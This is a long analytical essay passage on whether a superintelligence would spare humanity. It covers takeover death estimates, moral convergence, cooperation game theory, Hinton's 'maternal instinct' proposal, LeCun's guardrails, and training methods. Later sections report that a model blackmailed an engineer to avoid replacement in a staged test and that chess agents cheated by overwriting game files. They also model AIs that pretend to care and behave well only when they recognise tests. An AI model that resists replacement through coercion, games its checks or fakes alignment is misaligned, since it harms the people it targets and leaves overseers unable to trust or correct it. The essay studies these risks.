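Christiano estimates about a 50% chance that a takeover kills billions, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate. Both rely on much the same arguments about slight care, trade and how few resources it would take to keep humans alive, so their agreement adds little evidence. Soares hadn't tried to work out a number and wasn't sure whether it would be above 90%. One commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely given a takeover. The commenter later added that both now seemed notably less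 likely.

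## Whether greater intelligence brings kindness or cooperation

Greenblatt and Christiano treat an AI's care for humans as something it might acquire by accident or from training. A superintelligence might also come to care about humans through reasoning. Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent agents would come to accept the same moral truths and act on them. If it is correct, and if those truths require treating humans well, people would be safe with any sufficiently intelligent machine, whatever its makers had trained it to want. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (2026) describes a looser version, that more intelligent systems will also be more moral, as an unspoken assumption about AI in general.

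Some people expect a clever agent to cooperate because it would see that cooperation is in its own interest. This argument doesn't rely on moral truths, but it applies only when the other party has something to offer.

### The argument for moral convergence

To show that a superintelligence would treat people well, the argument needs four premises:

1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
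3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. Acting on them would be good for humans.

Someone who was 80% confident of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident of the conclusion.

Philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality disagree about two of the premises. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) reports their answers to a 2020 survey. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has some motivation to do it. From these figures alone, the share who hold both views could be between 7% and 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true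 figure is probably lower.

### Whether there are moral truths

Peter Singer, a philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty, came to moral realism late. As a student in the 1960s, he thought moral judgements only expressed people's attitudes. He then largely adopted the view of his Oxford teacher R. M. Hare, who held that a moral judgement is a kind of command that the speaker must be willing to apply to everyone. On Hare's view, a man who says he may own slaves must accept that someone else would be allowed to own him if their positions were reversed.

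In the Future of Life Institute's interview *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Singer says it bothered him that the slave owner could stop using moral words and Hare couldn't say what mistake the slave owner was making. Singer wanted to show that the slave owner was being unreasonable, whatever words he used.

Singer found a better answer in the work of Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who thought a few moral principles were self-evident to anyone who considered them carefully. One is that no moment of a person's life matters more than another merely because of when it comes. Another is that one individual's good is no more important than anyone else's. Singer compares these principles to truths of logic and mathematics, which we also can't discover by observing the world. He thinks rational aliens could discover the same principles. He isn't certain of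 any of this, and accepts that the debate may end in stalemate.

Singer's main evidence is that evolution doesn't seem to explain the belief in impartiality. It can explain why incest disgusts people even when they can't say what harm it does. But a creature that cared as much about strangers as about its own children would probably leave fewer descendants. Thinkers in many separate cultures have nonetheless arrived at something like impartiality, and Singer suggests that they got there by reasoning. *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) uses this kind of argument to defend objective ethics against the charge that evolution undermines it, and to argue that reason favours impartial concern over self-interest.

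But evolution also explains very well why creatures think their own pain is bad. If an evolutionary explanation discredits a belief, it discredits this one too, and there is little point in weighing everyone's suffering equally if suffering isn't bad. Singer could reply that we know pain is bad because we feel it. But a mother might say she knows just as directly that her child matters more to her than a stranger does, and Singer wants to treat that conviction as a product of evolution.

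Impartiality may also have spread because it was useful. The thinkers Singer has in mind mostly lived in large societies, where strangers had to trade and obey the same laws, and rules that favour nobody help with both. If that is why their views converged, a machine with no need to live among strangers might not adopt them.

### Whether a superintelligence would discover them

If there are moral truths that people can find by thinking, it would be strange if a system that was better than people at nearly every kind of thinking couldn't find them too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligence overlook this because they use the word "intelligence" in two ways. Such people mean general intelligence like ours, only greater, when they say that a machine could escape human control, but they mean only skill at achieving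 a given goal when they say that it could have any goal, as the orthogonality thesis claims.

Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a program assume it could realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. They also assume it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and so is best avoided. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a program that can think about the world beyond the board couldn't also think about whether its goal is worth pursuing.

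There is some reason to draw this line, though. A program built to win has a use for the thought about being switched off, because that thought helps it win. It may have no use for the thought that something else matters more, since acting on it would make the program win less often. The program could still understand that second thought, and might need to in order to predict what its opponent would do.

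Dung similarly replies that, under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could be excellent at moral reasoning and still not care about its conclusions. It might write better papers on ethics than any philosopher and give the correct answer whenever someone asked what it ought to do, yet have no motivation to do it.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests a closer connection between intelligence and morality. According to Dung, Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that people learn to respond to the moral features of a situation partly in the same way they learn to respond to its other features. If machines learned this way too, it might be hard to remove their moral sensitivity without damaging their general intelligence. But the evidence comes from human brains, and most children learn about the world from people they love and depend on, whereas a machine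 could learn to predict how people feel without depending on anyone's affection.

A superintelligence might also be able to state moral truths without really understanding them. A work published by Oxford University Press argues that a superintelligence could reliably benefit creatures like us only if it understood first-hand what it is like to have goals that can be thwarted and experiences that can be distressing. If that is right, a machine without feelings might know that people call torture wrong but have only a shallow understanding of why.

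### Whether moral belief moves anyone to act

A patient who believes that a drug cures an infection will take it only if she also wants to get better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), the dominant view, which goes back to Hume, is that moral beliefs work the same way. Someone who believes that she ought to keep a promise will keep it only if she also has a suitable desire, such as wanting to be a good person or to keep her neighbours' respect.

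Philosophers who reject Hume's view, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, think a moral belief can motivate a person without an earlier desire. They point out that people's motives usually change when their moral beliefs do. If a woman on her way to keep a promise decides that she ought to stop and help an injured stranger instead, she will normally feel moved to stop. Hume's followers can explain why this happens so reliably by saying that most people have a standing desire to do what is right, but a machine might not have one.

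Even if Nagel and McDowell are right, the motivation might be weak. Plato thought philosopher-kings could be trusted with unchecked power because their knowledge of the good would overrule all their other inclinations. People who would trust any superintelligence because it would know what was right rely on much the same idea. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the claim that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives. People can know what is right but be too tired, depressed or weak-willed to do it, or want something else more.

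Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but owned more than 600 people over his lifetime. Singer argues that rational aliens could also act against their moral judgment. They might see that human interests deserve as much weight as their own, but still kill and eat people because they like the taste of human flesh so much.

The motivation might not need to be strong, though. If sparing humanity would use less than a billionth of the resources a superintelligence could eventually reach, as Greenblatt estimates, a moral belief could save humanity even if it motivated the machine only slightly. Jefferson would have had to give up much of his wealth to follow his principles, while the machine would have to give up almost nothing. So the disagreement about whether moral belief motivates at all matters much more here than the one about how strongly it does.

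Dung argues that even internalism wouldn't guarantee that a superintelligence would act on the moral views it stated. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist but say he isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because he uses "ought" to mean only what other people call obligatory. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. That conclusion would be about what counts as a moral judgement and wouldn't stop the superintelligence from killing people.

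This creates a problem for the whole argument. If "discovering" a moral truth means being able to work out and state the right answer, a superintelligence would probably discover it but might not act on it. If it means forming a judgement that necessarily motivates the one who makes it, a superintelligence that discovered a moral truth would have some motivation to act on it, but great intelligence would not guarantee that it discovered one.

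### Whether a machine would change its own goals

Müller and Cannon's strongest evidence is that people change their goals by thinking about them. A person raised to value only counting grains of sand could ask herself whether this was worthwhile, and stop. A more intelligent being would presumably be at least as able to do this.

Dung replies that a superintelligence could change its goals but would usually have no reason to. In a short summary of his paper, he gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer stopped wanting this, he might join the other side, making his original team less likely to win. Changing his goal would therefore be a mistake by the standard of the goal he has now. Likewise, an agent that wants only paperclips would expect fewer paperclips if it came to want something else.

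This explains why an agent with a single goal would keep it, but humans have many concerns and judge each against the others. A person who gives up counting sand probably does so because she is also lonely, or bored, or worried about her family. An AI whose preferences were a jumble, as Christiano expects, might do the same. If it cared about the welfare of others, reflection could lead it to extend that concern to people it had overlooked. But it might also decide that the concern conflicted with something it cared about more, and drop it. It is harder to see how reflection could produce care in an agent that had none.

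Dung thinks current methods of building AI give some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's behaviour and adjust the system so that it scores higher. They can train a system to score very highly on almost any measure, including silly ones. One system meant to play a video game became very good at collecting points by moving in circles indefinitely.

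Playing a video game takes much less than superintelligence, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train a system to solve a wide range of complex real problems whatever they rewarded it for. If only certain rewards would work, such as rewards for helping people with their work, the system's abilities might limit what goals it could have. But a system trained to help people might still help them only to get a high score.

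### Whether the moral truths would favour humans

Even a superintelligence that discovered the moral truths and acted on them might not spare humanity. Singer thinks everyone's interests count equally, including those of conscious machines. In a 2015 passage collected on the quotations page *friendly AI*, he says that if other conscious and intelligent beings replaced humans, this would not in itself be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. He worries about whether an AI would promote the wellbeing of all the sentient beings it encountered, itself included.

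Humans might do very badly under an AI that wanted as much happiness as possible, even if it sincerely cared about them. As a rough calculation, suppose that leaving Earth intact meant giving up a trillion stars, about a billionth of those within the AI's reach, and that each star could support as many happy minds as there are people on Earth. The AI would then sacrifice a trillion happy lives for each one it saved. Even if it had to give up only a trillionth of its stars, it would sacrifice a billion for each one. It would therefore have a strong moral reason to use Earth for something else.

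Humans would fare better under other moral theories. If killing innocent people is wrong even when it leads to more happiness overall, the AI would have to find another way to increase happiness. It would also have to keep its promises and might have to respect people's claim to their planet. So moral convergence can be relied on to protect humanity only if the machine converges on a morality with firm limits on what it may do to individuals. Singer's arguments for moral truth are arguments for impartiality, which doesn't by itself supply those limits.

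According to an Oxford University Press publication, superintelligences trying to understand why the universe exists might discover something no human has considered, such as a God or a cosmic purpose to which people are irrelevant. Even a machine designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set people aside. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it. They note that extinction might not involve harming anyone.

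If humanity's extinction were morally best, Dung thinks people probably ought not to resist it. That may be good ethics, but it implies that a perfectly moral superintelligence could be fatal to humans. Singer himself doesn't rely on a machine working out ethics without help. In his column *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (World Economic Forum, 2016), he discusses the ethics of driverless cars and calls teaching ethics to a superintelligence a far more daunting task.

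### Whether clever agents cooperate more

An intelligent agent might also treat people well out of self-interest. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. The winner was one of the simplest, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

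Tit for tat never beats the program it is playing against, so it may seem odd that it could win a tournament. We can see how by using the buyer and seller's payoffs again (3 each for honesty, 1 each for cheating, and 5 and 0 if only one cheats). Over 200 rounds, the totals are:

| | Against tit for tat | Against a constant cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat scores | 600 | 199 |
| A constant cheat scores | 204 | 200 |

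Tit for tat loses to the cheat by 5 points, but it scores 600 whenever it meets another copy of itself. If a fraction $f$ of the players use tit for tat and the rest always cheat, tit for tat does better on average when

$$600f + 199(1-f) > 204f + 200(1-f)$$

which is true if $f$ is more than 1/397. About one honest player in 400 is enough to make honesty pay. A superintelligence could work this out easily, and it might avoid the misunderstandings and fits of temper that lead people into pointless feuds.

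But the result depends on the rules of the game. Every program has the same moves and payoffs, and no program can delete another or take its points. Each can also hurt another badly by refusing to cooperate. Humans facing a superintelligence might have none of these protections.

The effect of losing them is easiest to see in a simpler game. Each round, the machine can help humans at a cost of $c$ to itself, and humans can help the machine, which is worth $b$ to it. Humans stop helping for good if the machine ever fails to help them. By the same reasoning as for the buyer and seller's repeated deals, with $\delta$ again the weight given to the next round, the machine will go on helping only if

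$$\delta b \ge c$$

Suppose that helping humans costs the machine 1 unit a round. If human help is worth 3 units to it, the machine will cooperate as long as $\delta$ is at least a third. If human help is worth 1.1, $\delta$ must be at least 0.91. If human help is worth only 0.5, the machine will stop however patient it is. Greater intelligence would help the machine notice both when cooperation was worthwhile and when it had stopped being so. It might also lower $b$, because a more intelligent machine would probably find it easier to do without people.

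People don't always calculate the benefits of cooperating. Many tip at restaurants they will never visit again. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes Bostrom's explanation that members of an intelligent social species may feel loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care about their reputation, but an artificial mind needn't care about any of these things for their own sake. Human habits of cooperation can therefore protect a weak person even when others no longer benefit from cooperating. We can't assume that a machine would have such habits if it cooperated only because it had calculated the benefits.

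### What games between equals can show

Experimenters can test whether more intelligent players cooperate more, but the results may have more than one explanation. If people with high scores on a reasoning test cooperated more in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they might be kinder, or they might just be better at seeing that cheating now would cost them money later.

One way to tell whether the high scorers' extra cooperation is calculated is to announce which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a player for cheating in that round, so a player who cooperates only to avoid punishment will cheat. If the extra cooperation disappeared in the last round, it was probably calculated. The same test would work for language models. More time to reason might make a model more cooperative in a long game, by letting it predict the punishment for cheating, and less cooperative in a one-round game,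 by letting it work out that cheating always gives a higher payoff.

The dictator game is a better model of how the powerful treat the powerless than the last round, in which both players can still hurt each other. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who can do nothing about it. Hume's weak creatures were in the second player's position. The experimenters would also have to convince the first player that nobody would ever find out what he had done, since otherwise he might be generous to protect his reputation.

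Even this would leave a large gap in the evidence. A person who gives away three dollars in a laboratory has never had the chance to take everything the other player owns. A language model's training data probably includes a great deal about these games, so the model may recognise one. Its choice could then reflect what people usually write about the dictator game rather than what the model would do with real power.

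### Whether knowledge widens moral concern

As people have learned more over the centuries, many countries that once allowed slavery have banned it, and laws have come to protect some animals that people used to torment for fun. If growing knowledge caused this growing concern, we might expect a superintelligence to care about more creatures than we do.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejects the orthogonality thesis. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes one of his reasons, that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can't also believe that education and knowledge make people morally better. Dung discusses Aaronson's main example, that very few great scientists supported the Nazis and most outstanding researchers soon left Germany and Austria.

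That is weaker evidence than it seems. Many of the scientists who left were Jewish, and the Nazis had dismissed them from their posts. They didn't need unusual moral insight to see what was wrong with a government persecuting them. Two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were enthusiastic Nazis. More than half of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

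Aaronson's argument also presents a false choice. Education could make people better because most already care about others to some extent, and it shows them whom they have been hurting. It might not improve an agent that didn't already care about others.

The main rival explanation is that people extend their concern when doing so requires little sacrifice or benefits them. Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century, when people knew much more about whales than ever before. Countries agreed to stop commercial whaling only in 1982, after whales had become scarce and other products had replaced most of what people had made from them. Farmed animals also fit this explanation, since people have kept confining them in huge numbers while learning more about what they can feel.

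Usefulness can explain some of the expansion of political rights. Governments often gave working men the vote when they needed soldiers or feared a revolt. This kind of cooperation would not protect people once a superintelligence neither needed nor feared them.

The abolition of slavery is harder to explain in this way. When Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid slave owners 20 million pounds, around 5% of a year's national income. Historians disagree about how profitable the slave plantations still were, and a large revolt in Jamaica had recently frightened the government. But hundreds of thousands of British people had signed petitions against slavery, and most of them stood to gain nothing from ending it. They were willing to give up a share of income tens of millions of times larger than the share of its resources that Greenblatt thinks an AI would have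 to give up to spare humanity.

Enslaved people also helped change British minds. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read account of his life in 1789. Humans could likewise explain to a superintelligence what it was like to be them, which whales and hens can't do. This would work only if something in the machine responded to what it learned. Equiano's readers already thought cruelty and the separation of families were terrible, and he showed them these things were happening to people like him.

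The same is true of concern for animals less like us. In 2021, a review for the British government found strong evidence that octopuses and crabs can feel pain, and the following year Parliament included them in a law that requires ministers to consider animals' welfare. The evidence changed the law because enough people already cared about pain. A machine that didn't care about pain could accept all the review's findings and use them only to predict how an octopus would react.

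## Whether compassion can be trained into AI

A superintelligence may never start caring about people just by thinking or learning more, so its developers might have to build that care into it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI systems something like a mother's instincts.

### Hinton's proposal

Hinton put the idea forward in August 2025 at Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Hinton expects any smart AI agent to quickly acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control. He doesn't think people could dominate a system much cleverer than they are. So he looked for cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and the only example he could find was a baby controlling its mother.

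Zhao (2025) reported in December that Hinton admitted he had held this view for only a few months. Hinton has repeated it often since. At a 2026 conference in Toronto, he said people need to make AIs "care more about us than they do about themselves", and called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far" (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). In October 2026, at the Starmus science festival in Tenerife, he gave a fuller argument that a caring AI would choose to go on caring.

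Hinton doesn't expect kindness to come with intelligence. According to El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, he thinks developers must cultivate it from the start, partly by choosing what a system reads. He asks whether you would teach your child to read using the diaries of serial killers. He also doubts that companies will make the effort. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that someone with stock options who wanted to reach a trillion dollars quickly would "just build a huge computer and get on with it", while someone interested in humanity's future might try many ways of developing better beings.

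Hinton hasn't said how to build a maternal AI, and IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) notes that researchers have no reliable way to ensure that a superintelligence would put human safety first.

His example also shows less control than it seems to. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or what she does for a living. Its crying works because she already cares. So the example shows that a strong party who cares will respond to a weak one, not that the weak one is in charge.

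Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, quotes Hinton's remark that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Hinton meant this as a reason to prefer mothers, but if developers built a bad one by mistake, people couldn't fire it either. Boran also reports that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly disagreed with Hinton and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Even if Hinton's plan worked perfectly, it would do much more for people's survival and welfare than for their self-government.

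### How maternal care works

Hormones drive much of mammals' care for their young. According to illuminem, oestrogen and progesterone prepare the body for birth, and hormones including prolactin and oxytocin help turn adults that would avoid infants into adults that can hardly resist caring for them. A female rat that has never been pregnant usually avoids pups, but she will often start caring for them after about a week in their company. A ewe learns her lamb's smell within a few hours of giving birth, and afterwards butts away other lambs that try to feed.

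In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré doubts that there is any automatic maternal instinct for developers to copy, because many women don't bond with their babies at once and the bond often develops over time. Boran calls the maternal metaphor sexist because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural for women.

The charge of sexism is a good reason to choose another name, but the proposal doesn't depend on mothers in particular, since fathers and adoptive parents also care for children. Harrison Dupré's point might help Hinton, because if people can learn to love a child without having been pregnant, perhaps a machine could learn to care too. But the same point also means that developers couldn't just find a maternal instinct and install it. Hinton says that social pressure helps to keep mothers caring, and a superintelligence wouldn't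 have to worry about disapproval.

The larger difference is in why the care exists. Children carry their parents' genes, so genes that lead parents to look after their young tend to spread. Humans and machines share no genes, and giving resources to humans wouldn't help a machine leave more copies of itself. People could change this by copying only the systems that treated them well, much as they bred friendly dogs from wolves. But this selection would last only as long as people decided which systems to copy.

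Evolution also puts limits on a mother's care. Suppose some extra care is worth $b$ to a baby and costs the mother's other children, including future ones, $c$. She is equally related to all of them, so natural selection favours giving the care only if $b > c$. The baby shares all its genes with itself but only half with a full sibling, so selection favours demanding the care whenever

$$b > \frac{c}{2}$$

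The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a mother and her baby can be in conflict over how much care the baby gets. If the care would help the baby by 3 units but harm its siblings by 4, the baby will cry for it and the mother will refuse. Some mothers give up a child altogether. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, European parents left huge numbers of babies at foundling homes, often because they were poor or unmarried, and many of the babies soon died.

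Parental care can also go to the wrong animal. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's own eggs out of the nest, even when the chick has grown much bigger than she is. She responds to the chick's calls, which sound like a whole nest of hungry warblers. An AI that learned to respond to signs of human happiness might likewise serve anything that produced those signs.

Developers can't copy evolution's method in any case, because nobody knows what it was. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed the problem on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He said it is easy to see how genes could make people want food that smells good, because smell is a simple chemical signal. It is harder to see how genes could make people reliably care about their standing with others, because no sensor detects it and the brain has to work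 it out from many bits of information.

Sutskever once wondered whether genes specify a location in the brain and make people care about whatever activity happens there. He rejected this because some people who had half their brain removed in childhood still have all the usual brain regions in the remaining half.

### Whether a machine needs a body to care

The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks maternal AI is implausible. According to Boran's summary, Thagard argues that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. A computer could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee that it would behave well if its incentives changed.

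For human survival, what a machine would do matters more than what it feels. A machine that felt nothing but kept protecting people even when it could easily stop would be as safe as one that loved them. Thagard may be right that a computer can't feel what a mother feels, but caring about human welfare for its own sake may not require oxytocin.

His worry about incentives is harder to answer. A mother's hormones help sustain her motive to care even when caring doesn't benefit her. A machine that produced kind words because they earned it a high score would have nothing similar to keep its behaviour steady once the scoring ended. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes writers who agree with Thagard but think the trouble goes beyond biochemistry, partly because simulated emotion is strategic. But a salesman's warmth is often strategic too, even though he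 has the hormones involved in caring. A body therefore isn't enough to make care genuine, which leaves open what would be.

### LeCun's guardrails

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of LeCun's own plan, which he calls objective-driven AI. In the LinkedIn post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, he proposed to "hardwire the architecture" of AI systems so that they could act only to complete objectives people gave them, subject to guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the main guardrails would be subservience to humans and empathy, and there would also be many simple rules, such as "Don't run people over."

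We could write such a system as one that searches for the plan $a$ that solves

$$\max_a\; G(a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad h_i(a) \le \ell_i$$

where $G(a)$ is how well the plan achieves the objective, $h_i(a)$ is how much harm of type $i$ the system predicts, and $\ell_i$ is the most it may do. This protects people more firmly than a preference for their welfare would. An AI with a slight preference might sacrifice humanity for enough galaxies, while an AI with a strict limit wouldn't do so for any number.

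But the limit applies only to the harm the system predicts. Suppose its predictor mistakes just one harmful plan in a million for a safe one. If the system considers a billion harmful plans, about a thousand will pass. If some of those also achieve the objective better than any safe plan, the system will choose one. A system that is better at searching will find more of these mistakes.

It is also unclear how anyone could hard-wire empathy. A programmer can write a rule about the speed of a robot's arm, but a system can judge whether someone is frightened or humiliated only from what it has learned about people. LeCun's plan therefore depends on training as well. His two main guardrails could also conflict if the system's owner ordered it to hurt someone. Hinton's plan avoids that conflict because an AI modeled on a mother wouldn't take orders, but this also leaves people with less control.

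### Sutskever's care for sentient life

Sutskever wants companies to build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". He thinks this might be easier than building one that cares only about humans, because the AI would itself be sentient. He suspects that human empathy, including people's limited empathy for animals, comes from modelling others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, since that is the most efficient way.

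Soares gives nearly the same account of human empathy but doubts that an AI would need the shortcut. Sutskever's argument seems to hold only if the AI is sentient and resembles people in the relevant ways, and nobody knows how to establish whether an AI is sentient.

Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing him, raised a different problem, which is that there could eventually be quadrillions of AIs, making humans a tiny fraction of sentient beings. With one quadrillion AIs and eight billion people, humans would make up about eight millionths. If the AI shared its resources equally among all sentient beings, humans would still have plenty, about 8,000 times the billionth of resources that Greenblatt treats as the most that sparing Earth would require. But an AI that wanted as much wellbeing as possible would probably favour the machines.

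Sutskever accepted that his criterion might not be the best one. He also said people might not like the results if a sufficiently powerful system cared for sentient life in a very single-minded way. He would therefore like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he isn't sure how to impose one. He hopes that if the first few very powerful systems care about people, things could go well "at least for quite some time".

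### What current training rewards

Developers already try to make AI systems behave as though they cared. They use several methods, usually on the same system.

The first is imitation. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of human writing. If it gave the correct word a probability of $p$, its penalty is

$$-\ln p$$

so it does best by giving high probabilities to whatever people really wrote. It pays the same penalty for misjudging a nurse's letter as for misjudging a blackmailer's. Imitation therefore rewards knowing how caring people talk and how cruel people talk, and which of them is likely to be talking now. Removing cruel texts, as Hinton suggests, would make cruelty less familiar to the model. It might also make the model worse at noticing when someone was in danger.

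Next, developers use feedback to favour some answers over others. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score $s$ that predicts which one they will prefer. A standard formula for the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If people prefer a warm answer to a blunt one three times out of four, the warm answer should score about 1.1 points more. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. This rewards answers that people like when they read them, which are not always the answers that do them good. For example, someone about to put his savings into a restaurant with little chance of success may prefer an adviser who praises the menu to one who warns him of the risk.

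Written principles can correct some of this. Developers can write a document describing how the system should behave, such as the constitution Anthropic published in 2026 for its Claude models, and have a model judge answers against it instead of asking people about every answer. Such a document could include an instruction to favour honest advice over flattery. The method rewards answers that the judge rates as fitting the document, so its results depend on how well the judge interprets the document.

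Character training aims to give a system traits that carry over to situations nobody thought of. Developers describe a personality, perhaps a curious and warm one, and train the system on conversations in which it behaves that way. This seems the closest of these methods to what Hinton wants, since a mother's care also extends to new dangers. But the training rewards acting in character, which a system could do without having the traits.

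### From caring behaviour to caring motives

All these methods score what a system produces. Suppose one system wants people to do well, a second wants high scores, and a third wants something else but behaves well so that developers won't change it. If all three give the same answers in training, they will get the same scores, so the scores won't favour the first system. Christiano made the same observation about chatbots.

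All three aren't necessarily equally likely. Training adjusts a system a little at a time, and it might reach real concern more easily than an elaborate pretence. A system that talks to millions of people about their troubles has to keep track of what would help them, and wanting to help them could be simpler than working out each time that helping will earn a high score. But a system that wanted high scores would do well on every training task, including those where people mistakenly reward bad advice. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, and it may vary from one system to the next.

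The obvious way to find out whether an AI has learned compassion is to test it in situations where caring gains it nothing. Rogelberg mentions an experiment in which AI systems playing chess cheated by overwriting the game's files or by getting moves from another chess program. Madata's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού* describes a model that tried to avoid being replaced by blackmailing an engineer over an affair it had read about in an email. That was a staged test and no real engineer was harmed, but in 2026 AI agents did harm outside parties while pursuing their tasks.

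The chess result provides little evidence about compassion, since nobody suffers when a program loses unfairly. The blackmail is more worrying, because the model could predict what would frighten the engineer and used that against him. This suggests that any care its training had instilled was too weak to outweigh another goal. It doesn't prove that the model cared only about itself, since a person who cares about others may also do something terrible to keep a job.

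Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret because an AI might behave better when it recognises an evaluation. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports that Hinton worries about this "Volkswagen effect", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when they detected an emissions test.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose we think it equally likely that a system cares about people or is pretending. A caring system passes every test. A pretender passes if it recognises the test, which it does with probability $w$, and otherwise fails. After the system has passed $n$ tests, the probability that it cares is

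$$\frac{1}{1+w^n}$$

If a system that only pretends to care would recognise 99% of tests, passing a thousand tests raises the probability that a system cares from 50% to more than 99.99%. If a pretender would recognise 99.99% of tests, the same result raises the probability only to about 52%. Developers would need to know how well a pretender could spot tests, and a superintelligence might be very good at it.

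The most important test is whether a system would spare people once it no longer needed them. Nobody can run this test safely, because developers would have to put the system in that position or convince it that it was there. They might instead examine its internal workings, which may differ with its motives even when its answers don't. But Hinton expects AI systems to become harder to understand as they develop more efficient languages of their own, and he doesn't think people have much time left to intervene while they can still follow what the systems are doing.

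### Whether a caring system would keep its care

An AI trained to be compassionate might later learn to rewrite its own code and be able to remove that compassion. At Ai4, Hinton said that most "super-intelligent caring AI mothers" wouldn't want to get rid of the maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. According to Magdaleno, he expanded on this in Tenerife, saying that a mother might want to sleep when her baby cries but wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer without them.

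This is Dung's point about the footballer applied to care. To see how it works, suppose an AI divides its resources between humans and some project of its own. If humans get a share $x$, the AI rates the outcome as

$$(1-\alpha)\ln(1-x) + \alpha\ln x$$

where $\alpha$ is again how much it cares about humans. The rating is highest when $x = \alpha$, so an AI with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives humans 10% of its resources. It can also rate what would happen if it redesigned itself to give them a different share. Ratings closer to zero are better:

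| Share humans would get after the redesign | Rating by an AI that now gives 10% | Rating by an AI that now gives 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.47 | −0.06 |
| 10% | −0.33 | −0.13 |
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The AI that gives 10% would refuse to cut its care to 1%, even though it would be content with 1% after the change. Hinton's argument is correct for such an agent.

Whether an AI would keep its compassion depends on what sort of care it has. A mother who hears her baby cry has an urge to stop the noise, and she also wants the baby to be well. Having the urge wouldn't by itself make her want to keep it, and people often try to get rid of urges such as the urge to smoke. Similarly, an AI that found human distress unpleasant, but didn't otherwise mind what happened to humans, might remove its own sensitivity to distress. So "instinct" may be the wrong thing to aim for. Hinton's argument works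 only if the AI wants people to do well, whether or not it is around to notice.

An AI that wanted to keep its care could also lose it by accident. A system that rebuilt itself many times would have to carry the care over each time, into designs that might represent the world quite differently. If each redesign had a 99.9% chance of preserving the care, the chance that it survived a thousand redesigns would be

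$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For that figure to be 99%, each redesign would have to be about 99.999% reliable. A caring AI would have a strong reason to check its work and improve itself slowly, but it might not be able to if it were competing with less careful systems.

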